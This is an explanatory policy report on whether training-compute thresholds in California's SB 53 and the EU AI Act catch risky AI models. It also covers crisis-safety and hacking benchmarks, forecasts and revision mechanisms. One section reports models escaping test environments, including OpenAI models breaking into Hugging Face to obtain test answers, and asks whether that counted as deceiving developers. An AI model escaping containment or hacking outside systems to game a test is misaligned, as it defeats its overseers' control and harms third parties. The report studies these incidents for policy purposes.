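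A model's age seems to matter more than its size in how safely it responds to people in a mental health crisis. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) sent models 2,046 messages and graded the replies on a scale that psychologists and people with lived experience helped design. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model of its generation, gave safer replies than the older GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the best models, although it is below both compute thresholds.

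Current models are still not reliable in a crisis. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested GPT-5 and three open-weight models in 2,160 invented crises. Of the replies that weren't neutral, 34 percent made things worse in cases involving suicide and 55 percent did in cases involving homicide. The safety of small models can also be fragile. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which used images as well as text, GPT-5 nano had the best score for helping safely but was the most sensitive to small changes in the input.

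Older small models are also more likely to give false answers. Llama 3.1-8B, a 2024 model that people still download in large numbers, scored 26 percent on GPQA Diamond, a four-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing would score 25 percent. A model of the same size from May 2025 scored 61 percent. Few users ask such questions, but a model that scores close to chance on them is likely to be wrong about other specialized subjects too.

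These results change the earlier example, which assumed that a conversation with Model B, the popular below-line model, was a tenth as likely to do harm as one with Model A. If it is instead three times as likely, which was the difference between open-weight and closed models in the robot test, Model B has 1,500 harmful conversations a day rather than 50, while Model A still has 10. The real ratio will vary by use, but it may well be greater than one.

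### Hacking and biology

The most capable models are the larger risk in hacking. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model on their hacking tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely, or about 20 hours for a human expert. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

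The averages don't show that Kimi K3 broke into the whole network in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). A real company might notice the first failed attempt, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

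The testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public uses those models with the safeguards on, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did not refuse to develop attacks. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also get around any safeguards it has. Some attackers may therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from the strongest closed one.

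The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was right, so a wrong answer would count as a failure of safeguards even though it might not help anyone.

Specialized biological models are a separate problem because some of them need very little compute. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and was selective, but further training by someone else might undo it.

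### Which dangers a capability tier suits

A benchmark measures what a model does when somebody asks. How much harm follows also depends on how many people ask, what else they need and whether anyone stops them. A violation rate of 73 percent on 270 harmful instructions therefore does not measure how often hospital staff would give such instructions. Hacking tests come closer to measuring real harm, because the model has to complete the attack and a computer can check that it worked.

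The evidence supports a stricter tier for the most capable models to guard against serious cyberattacks, because models differ widely on tasks that resemble real attacks. The same reasoning should hold for biological weapons, but the public tests described here don't establish which models could give correct and useful help. Small models may already be good enough for scams, deepfakes and disinformation, so a tier for the strongest models wouldn't cover many of the tools that criminals use. It also wouldn't cover much of the bad advice, which older and cheaper models give more often.

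A tier based on ability would cover different models from one based on compute. Any threshold for general ability that included GPT-5 in August 2025 would also have included Kimi K2.5, or a model very close to it, by January 2026. The EU's compute threshold puts GPT-5 in the strictest tier but not Kimi K2.5.

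## How the compute line performed in 2026

Kimi K2.5 caught up with GPT-5 using about a tenth of the compute, but newer models had overtaken GPT-5 by then. Anthropic provided stronger evidence against the American line on December 4, 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added in a post on X that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that some were well below the line. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) summarized the post.

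A first filter is supposed to catch the world's most capable models, but a regulator who looked only at models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have missed some of them when they came out.

### What Anthropic disclosed and what it kept secret

McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. One of them was Vladimir Nesov, who joined a discussion on the forum LessWrong that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov infers the size of a model from its price, an assumed profit margin and an assumption about how fully the chips are used. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. After the disclosure he changed this to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. By the usual formula, the two guesses give:

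6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The first total is three times the American threshold, and the second is below it. Nesov chose the new figures to fit Anthropic's statement, so they don't confirm it, but they show that an outsider can tell little about training compute from prices.

Nesov also had to guess how many bits Anthropic's chips used for each number. Many chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and California's law counts every operation equally. The same chips running for the same time could therefore perform 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the line, or 1.4 × 10^26, which is above it.

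Anthropic did not publish a total for any model or name the models below the line. McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, backslashN reported, so those models did not fall below the line because Anthropic counted only the main training run. The clarification does not cover how Anthropic counts the compute a larger model used to produce training material.

A developer could train a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and then use 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train a smaller one on its output. California's definition counts the compute for the smaller model's own training and later modifications but does not mention the larger model's training. The smaller model would therefore probably fall below the line, even though its abilities depend on a training run above it. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by training it on output from Mythos 5.

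"Most" also leaves room for the strongest Claude models to be above the line. Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable are above it, and that Opus 5.5 probably is too. If he is right, the best models were still above the line, but those just behind them were not, including some that had led the field a few months earlier.

The disclosure is credible, even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking efficient. McCandlish acknowledged that it gave competitors information AI companies normally keep secret, and he used it to argue for a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. But outsiders can't work out from it how many leading models fell below the line.

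### A rich company below the line

Anthropic stayed under 10^26 FLOP even though it could afford a larger training run. Epoch AI's Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, less than 1 percent of that quarter's spending. A company can run many experiments and serve millions of customers without any single model crossing the compute line.

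McCandlish drew a similar conclusion. He wrote that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on them, even if training runs hardly grow. He still considers compute an important basis for AI research, but he wants regulators to look beyond the size of a single run and also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

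On LessWrong, backslashN thought this was bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters, because dangerous models might not need such clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities take. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then had cut the requirement to a third. Matching Fable 5.0 would then take 10^26 FLOP, which is the American line. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls to a third in about seven months.

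The disclosure is less damaging to the EU's threshold. Anthropic expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models than the current American one, which implies that some were trained with an amount of compute between the two.

### One large model brings in the company

Training most of its models below 10^26 FLOP does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above that line, or by starting a run that it intends to take that far, under the definitions reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, which set no time limit.

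If Mythos or Fable crossed the line, Anthropic has the company-wide duties of a large frontier developer, including publishing a safety framework. Other duties apply to individual models. Anthropic would have to publish a transparency report for Fable and report critical safety incidents involving it. For an Opus model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, it could do both voluntarily but would not have to.

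The compute line can miss a leading model even when the law covers its developer. The state then knows that the company exists and has a safety framework, but has no right to a report on that model.

### Why the law did not clearly require a report on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

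SB 53, which was already in force, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI told the public voluntarily and, according to its spokesperson, was in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. It is doubtful that the law required any of this.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, writing for the legal research group LawAI, compared the breach with the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and the breach caused nothing of the sort. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls. It has three conditions:

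- The model used deceptive techniques against the developer. This is uncertain, because the models may simply have tried every available way to solve the task.
- The deception happened outside an evaluation designed to produce it. This is arguably true, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

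KQED also blamed the narrow definition, but went further and reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena follow the wording more closely, since the exclusion applies to tests meant to elicit deception, not to hacking tests. A regulator could argue against them on the third condition, because the statute's list of routes to catastrophe includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that escape control. But a company deciding whether to report has at least a respectable argument for not doing so.

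McCandlish offered a different explanation. He wrote that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, and he attributed this finding to a California review. This explanation requires the models involved to have been below the threshold, but OpenAI has not published their training compute. Epoch AI speculatively estimated 6.6 × 10^25 for the earlier GPT-5, so GPT-5.6 Sol was plausibly below the threshold too, though the stronger unreleased model may not have been.

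The two explanations concern separate conditions, and SB 53 requires a report only if an incident meets both:

| | Present definition of an incident | Definition widened to include escapes without injury |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 | Report arguably not required | Report required |
| Models at or below 10^26 | No report required | No report required unless the line also comes down |

The narrow definition is the better-supported explanation, because it creates doubt about whether OpenAI had to report, whatever the models' compute was. The compute line may have been a second obstacle, but lowering it alone would not have settled the question. Widening the definition alone would have settled it only if at least one of the models responsible was above the line.

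New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect.

### What California's reviews cover

The review McCandlish meant was probably *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency prepared with four outside experts. It followed Governor Newsom's September order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and cases of agents defeating security measures. The governor presented the results on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

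The announcement's main recommendations fit both explanations of the breach. The agency wants to expand incident reporting, which would address the narrow definition. It also wants the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. These standards would make the law less dependent on the 10^26 threshold, although none of the main recommendations sets a new compute threshold. Others would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to develop its own successors.

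SB 53 separately requires the Department of Technology to report each year on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, so the department can recommend moving the compute line. The first assessment is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department doesn't have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", so the assessment could leave the main reason for the reporting gap unaddressed.

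The law also says the department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere, input from interested groups, and whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply. Definitions should be simple and, as far as possible, verifiable by outsiders. Most of these criteria favor a compute number over a test of abilities. Anthropic's disclosure weakens the case for compute on outside verification, since a careful outsider had overestimated the compute of some of Anthropic's models about fourfold.

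The California Department of Technology accepted public input only until June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and six months before Anthropic's disclosure. It can still consider both, because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence, but it can only advise. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions, but lawmakers replaced that power with the annual recommendations. Any change to the compute line now requires another act of the legislature.

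### What the companies asked for

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic described the 10^26 compute line as a starting point when it supported SB 53 in 2025, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the line to 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He does not know their compute figures, but he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently and that more of its models therefore fall below the current line.

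Critics charge that rules proposed by leading AI companies favor the incumbents. This criticism applies less to Anthropic's proposal, which would exempt start-ups by covering only large developers. It is stronger for companies that have just become large enough to be covered. If compliance cost $6 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $600 million, but less than 0.02 percent of what Anthropic spends on computing each year at its current rate. The state's proposal for baseline standards on all AI companies could create the same problem for much smaller firms, depending on what the standards require.

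A line at 10^25 would cover models like GPT-5, if Epoch's estimate is roughly right, and apparently a number of Claude models. It would not cover DeepSeek V4 Flash, at about 2.5 × 10^24. Anthropic's proposal would therefore help cover the leading developers' models that the current line misses, but it would do little about the cheap models that process so much of OpenRouter's traffic.

Arnold and Llerena focus on reporting instead. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and let an agency revise the list as it learns more. They also want governments to see more of what companies do with unreleased models, which can outperform public ones. Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*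 (2026). SB 53 requires transparency reports only when a model is released.

California has acted faster on oversight than on the compute line. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. According to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill around the start of December to strengthen AI safeguards and set "speed limits" on development.

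### What a handful of incidents can prove

One breach shows that a serious event can happen without a clear duty to report it, but not how often such events happen or whether models below the line cause fewer of them.

By July, two developers had publicly disclosed escapes by their models. In April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and it went on to reach the wider internet. One day before taking responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED noted that no other leading developer had disclosed anything similar, though others may have had escapes they didn't disclose. By November, the Governor of California was referring to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

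These cases involve advanced models, but they don't show that cheaper ones are safe. Suppose companies disclose ten escapes, nine of them by models above the line. If those models also underwent nine tenths of the hacking tests, the escape rate is the same on both sides of the line. A record with no escapes is also weak evidence of safety. A developer that ran 100 independent tests without an escape could say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about 3 percent, which is high for a company that runs thousands of tests.

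To compare the two groups, regulators would need each model's training compute, the number of tests and the number of escapes. They would also need to know how secure the test environment was and which safeguards the developer had switched off. Arnold and Llerena point out that the reports that state laws now require contain little more than a date and a short summary. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* urges California to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

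## Forecasts of how many models a line will catch

A compute line applies for years after lawmakers choose it, so they need some idea of how many models will be above it later. If there are too many, regulators can't examine them properly, and small companies take on duties meant for leading companies. Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 projected that the number would grow quickly, but neither included an estimate of how many important models would be below the line.

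### From total computing to a number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, starts from the world's supply of computing power. It projects how much will be available for AI each year and how much of that developers will use for training, then divides the training share among models of different sizes. Because all these inputs are uncertain, the paper uses a simulation that is run many times. Each run draws a plausible value for every input, allocates the year's training computing power to individual models and counts those above each line.

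An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the world's AI chips can do 10^28 operations in a year and developers spend 30 percent of that, or 3 × 10^27, on training:

| Size of model (FLOP) | Share of training budget | Average per model (FLOP) | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 50% | 3 × 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 30% | 3 × 10^25 | 30 |
| Below 10^25 | 20% | 10^24 | 600 |

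Five models are above the American line and 35 are above the EU line. If developers moved a tenth of their computing budget from the largest models to the middle group, the numbers would be 4 and 44. The forecast therefore depends on how developers divide their computing as well as on how much they have.

Kumar and Manning projected a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81 and the interval 45 to 148. They expected each year to add more models than the year before. They projected much steadier numbers for a line that moves to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

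### Three scenarios from Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead of the total supply of computing. It estimates the size of that run from the cost of the computer cluster, the computing each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then estimates how far other models fall below the largest one, using the pattern from 2010 to 2024. The count includes only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many users, and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model.

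| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models in 2030 | Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | Above 10^26 by start of 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario has 80 models above 10^26 by the start of 2028, about a year earlier than Kumar and Manning forecast that number. The aggressive scenario is hard to believe because its training runs would need about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while most estimates for all the world's AI are around 100 gigawatts. Epoch calls this scenario plausible but unlikely.

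Epoch also tested its method on past years. Using data only up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 at four compute levels and was wrong by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, its average error was 8.5 models. These errors are small for a line that catches 50 models a year, but a regulator who expects five could end up with none or ten.

### The forecasts against the count so far

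Epoch AI identified 33 models above the EU line, the latest from mid-2025. It listed another 22 that were probably below the line but couldn't be ruled out. To reach 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to add about 38 models a year, compared with about 15 a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to mid-2025. Reaching 103, the low end of the interval, would take only 20 a year, so the forecast for 10^25 still looks reasonable. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that people expected tens of models to cross the EU line in the coming months. The European Commission had not committed to changing the line, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

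The forecasts for 10^26 look too high. Epoch's median forecast was ten models by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its published estimates put only three above that line: Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Opus 4 is a guess between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it may be below the line. Undisclosed models such as Anthropic's Mythos could add to the three, but reaching 30 would take many of them. The conservative scenario of about ten models fits better.

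One reason is that the largest runs have not grown as fast as forecast. Epoch AI's median scenario assumes that they grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have grown from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 in July 2025 to about 3 × 10^27 by September 2026, but Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run that month. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slowdown to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways to improve a model, such as training it to reason. Epoch's Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 in 2025 would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company also needed those chips for experiments and for serving customers. He did not expect such a run before 2027.

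Chip sales also make it harder for the old trend to continue. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year, its share of the world's AI computing would have to rise sixfold in three years. That is possible for a while, because the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

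### How undisclosed compute weakens the check

Epoch rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models in its tally. Eight have no estimate, and Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that Epoch's collection of notable models is selected manually and is not a census.

When a developer publishes nothing useful, Epoch can estimate training compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose scores and compute are both known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. Epoch checked the method by hiding known compute figures and estimating them, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU line. For DeepSeek-V2,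 the estimate was almost five times too high.

The method tends to overestimate the compute used to train efficient models, because they perform well for the compute they used. It may therefore count a strong model as above the line when better training methods have brought it below. Epoch reduces the problem by fitting the curve only to fairly efficient models, and it doesn't use the method for reasoning models. But a regulator who relied on such estimates could overlook the models most likely to have fallen outside the tier.

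Secrecy also weakens the forecasts, because forecasters use models with known or estimated training compute to work out how developers divide their computing. In 2023, only 44 of 70 notable models had a compute figure. Epoch AI labels some figures in its database "speculative", which means they could be 30 times too high or too low. Outsiders can't check some forecasts at all. For example, in 2025 Epoch researchers expected GPT-6 to take more compute in its main training run than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but it doesn't publish training compute.

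### When a capability falls below the line

Raising a line that catches many models leaves more capable models below it. A regulator can't predict those models without knowing how fast methods will improve, and Epoch left that improvement out of its projections because the evidence was too weak. It cited estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Fifteen months later, *The Closing Window* (2026) gave a range from threefold to 60-fold.

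The date at which a capability falls below 10^25 depends on this rate and on how much compute the capability takes at first:

years = log(starting compute / 10^25) / log(yearly improvement)

Suppose a company first reaches a dangerous capability in January 2027. The table gives the month in which another developer could match it with 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute required | If the first model took 10^26 | If the first model took 5 × 10^26 |
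|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | February 2029 | July 2030 |
| 6-fold | April 2028 | March 2029 |
| 10-fold | January 2028 | September 2028 |

The dates span two and a half years, even though all three rates are within the published estimates. A regulator that scheduled its next review of the line for January 2029 could be a year late or 18 months early. At 60-fold progress, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model would fall below the line in under seven months.

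The rate may also change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That growth reflects larger training runs and longer reasoning as well as better methods, but it shows how quickly an extrapolation can go out of date.

Some improvements, such as the Transformer, also help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes of this kind, the adoption of the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. If small models gain less than the yearly average implies, the compute needed to reach a given capability will take longer to fall below 10^25 than the table indicates. But the study covers only the main training run, so it doesn't count the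 later gains from training models to reason.

*The Closing Window* points out that compute-based rules would probably stop working if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. That seems some way off. An RTX 4090 running for a year at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10^21 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would be within that chip's reach in five to six years, though its small memory would also be an obstacle.

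### Forecasts of which models people will use

Everyday harm depends on adoption, which is harder to forecast than compute. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, whose median forecast was that generative AI would assist with about 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. A regulator could use this forecast to judge how much people will rely on AI, but not whether the models they use will be above a compute line.

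Some researchers foresaw that strong models would become cheap. In 2024 CNAS predicted that capabilities would "proliferate rapidly", with the cost of training a model of a given ability falling about 1,000-fold in five years. That is roughly fourfold a year, or threefold from better methods if cheaper chips account for the rest. The "access effect" that Pilz and colleagues described supports the same prediction. These forecasts were right about the trend, but they concern who can build a capable model. The researchers gave no date or market share for cheap open-weight models, and they did not identify Chinese companies as the ones that would spread them.

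The trend's extent would have been hard to forecast, even after it had begun. On OpenRouter, the weekly share of Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 percent a year later. If the share had risen by the same number of points again, it would have reached about 59 percent in late 2026. If it had followed an S-shaped curve, as new products often do, it would have reached about 94 percent. In early December 2026, Chinese models in the top ten had 57.6 percent of tokens and American ones had about 9 percent, so the share of all Chinese models was between 58 and 91 percent. The S-curve forecast was too high, but a forecaster could not have known that from the first two figures.

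The result also depends on what the forecaster counts, so a useful forecast has to name its measure and date. In 2025 open-weight models gained share on OpenRouter but lost it among the companies Menlo Ventures surveyed. A prediction that they would gain share would have been right only by the first measure.

### What a regulator could act on

Forecasts one or two years ahead are good enough to plan staffing. A regulator could hire for the low end of the range and arrange for outside evaluators to help if the count approaches the high end. A forecast that is too high does little harm. A mistake about methods is more serious, because a dangerous model could be on sale before anyone has a duty to test it. It therefore makes sense to schedule reviews of the line for the early end of the range, which is January 2028 in the example.

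Early signals are more useful than a single predicted date, provided the regulator decides beforehand what to measure and how to respond. For example, the regulator could promise to review the line within 60 days if a model below the line matched the test scores of a model above it that was less than six months old. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 in January 2026, which would probably have set off this signal almost a year before Anthropic's disclosure. But designing a signal to fit a known case is easy, and a regulator would want to know how often it gave false alarms.

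OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a similar arrangement for developers. They would set common limits based partly on loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps forecast a model's strength after its main training run, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A regulator would also need test results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing power. If other developers published the same figures, forecasters could replace one of their main assumptions with data.

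Forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same questions, make it possible to compare forecasters. The usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)^2

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave it a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. It happened in July 2025. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The two groups scored about 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. One question can't establish who forecasts better, but this result is a reason not to treat a tournament's average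 as a safe upper limit on progress.

Tournaments also need questions that somebody can answer afterwards. The AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission of models that meet the 10^25 threshold, and requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Those notifications and the list could settle questions about that threshold. For questions about models below it, the regulator would need confidential compute figures from developers and could publish only the totals. California's Department of Technology could publish such forecasts in its yearly assessment and score the previous year's. If far fewer than nine in ten outcomes fell within the forecasts' 90 percent intervals, the department would know to plan for a wider range.

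## Ways to revise or replace the line

A forecast or an early signal is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it. Governments can move the compute line or sort models by something else, such as the number of users, the developer, test results or reported harm.

An invented case makes the designs easier to compare. On March 1, 2027, a company with 40 employees publishes Model C, an open-weight chatbot that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. The company had $10 million in revenue the previous year and spends $50 million a year on research. The number of monthly users grows steadily to 100 million by June 1, including 60 million in the EU, and then levels off. In every country, half of the users have the company's own app and half use apps from businesses that downloaded the model. Model C is below every compute line now in force for the strictest tier.

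### Amending the EU line

The European Commission can change the 10^25 line without a new law through a delegated act, a rule it writes under a power that legislators have given it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, requires the Commission to update the line "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements as one reason.

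The Commission first consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months.

The Commission has no deadline for revising the compute threshold and decides for itself what changes are necessary. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in December.

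Over the same period, the EU changed other parts of the Act through its full legislative process, which is supposed to be slower. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it was adopted less than eight months later, on July 8, 2026. Legislators had a deadline because those rules would otherwise have applied from August 2, but no similar deadline forces a decision on the compute line.

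If the Commission noticed Model C on June 1, 2027, and took three months to write a delegated act, the new line would take effect between December 2027 and March 2028. To cover Model C, it would also have to be set below a third of its present level.

### California's yearly advice

California's Department of Technology gives yearly advice on the line, but only the legislature can change it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes this advice as a feedback loop that should keep the law from always having to catch up. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* instead predicts that the law will need repeated updates because algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months.

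At that rate, the line would need a tenfold correction about every four and a half years, which a legislature can manage. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would need one about every 15 months. A California law normally takes effect on January 1 of the year after it passes, so advice delivered in January usually changes the rules no sooner than the following January. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen sixfold.

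The department's instructions are also narrow, and nobody has asked it whether cheap models behind the frontier have become dangerous. The statute, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, directs the department to keep the definitions focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and on well-resourced developers. The department must also follow any definition in federal law that fits the statute's purposes.

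The department's first advice is due on January 1, 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI legislation that month. If legislators responded to Model C in a bill that summer, the change would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. Waiting for the department's next advice would delay it until 2029. To cover Model C, legislators would have to cut the line more than 33-fold, and the company would still have only the lighter duties because its revenue is so low.

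### Reviews on a fixed schedule

A law can also set dates on which a regulator must reconsider the line. Six-monthly reviews kept computer export controls fairly current, but only while one administration wanted the reviews. President Biden's AI order required the Commerce Department to update the 10^26 line regularly, but the number had not changed when President Trump revoked the order 15 months later. SB 1047 would have let a California agency update the bill's compute thresholds for both original training and fine-tuning.

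Researchers use the term planned adaptive regulation for programs that commit in advance to gathering new evidence and revising their rules in response. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked at 32 American health, safety and environmental programs and found only five that did both.

Since 1977, for example, the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. Even so, the agency revised its standards for particle pollution only three times over the next 30 years, in 1987, 1997 and 2006. The five-year deadline mattered largely because outsiders could sue to enforce it. The 1997 revision followed a lawsuit by the American Lung Association over a missed deadline.

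Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener later studied periodic reviews for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey for the conference that found agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". Every agency said that reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time, and more often where the science or technology was changing, though the agencies were judging their own work.

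GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) found that reviews required by law usually led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to action more often. Agencies probably choose to review rules they already think are wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that compulsory reviews are useless. Still, a deadline can at most ensure that an agency makes a decision, which may be a poor one.

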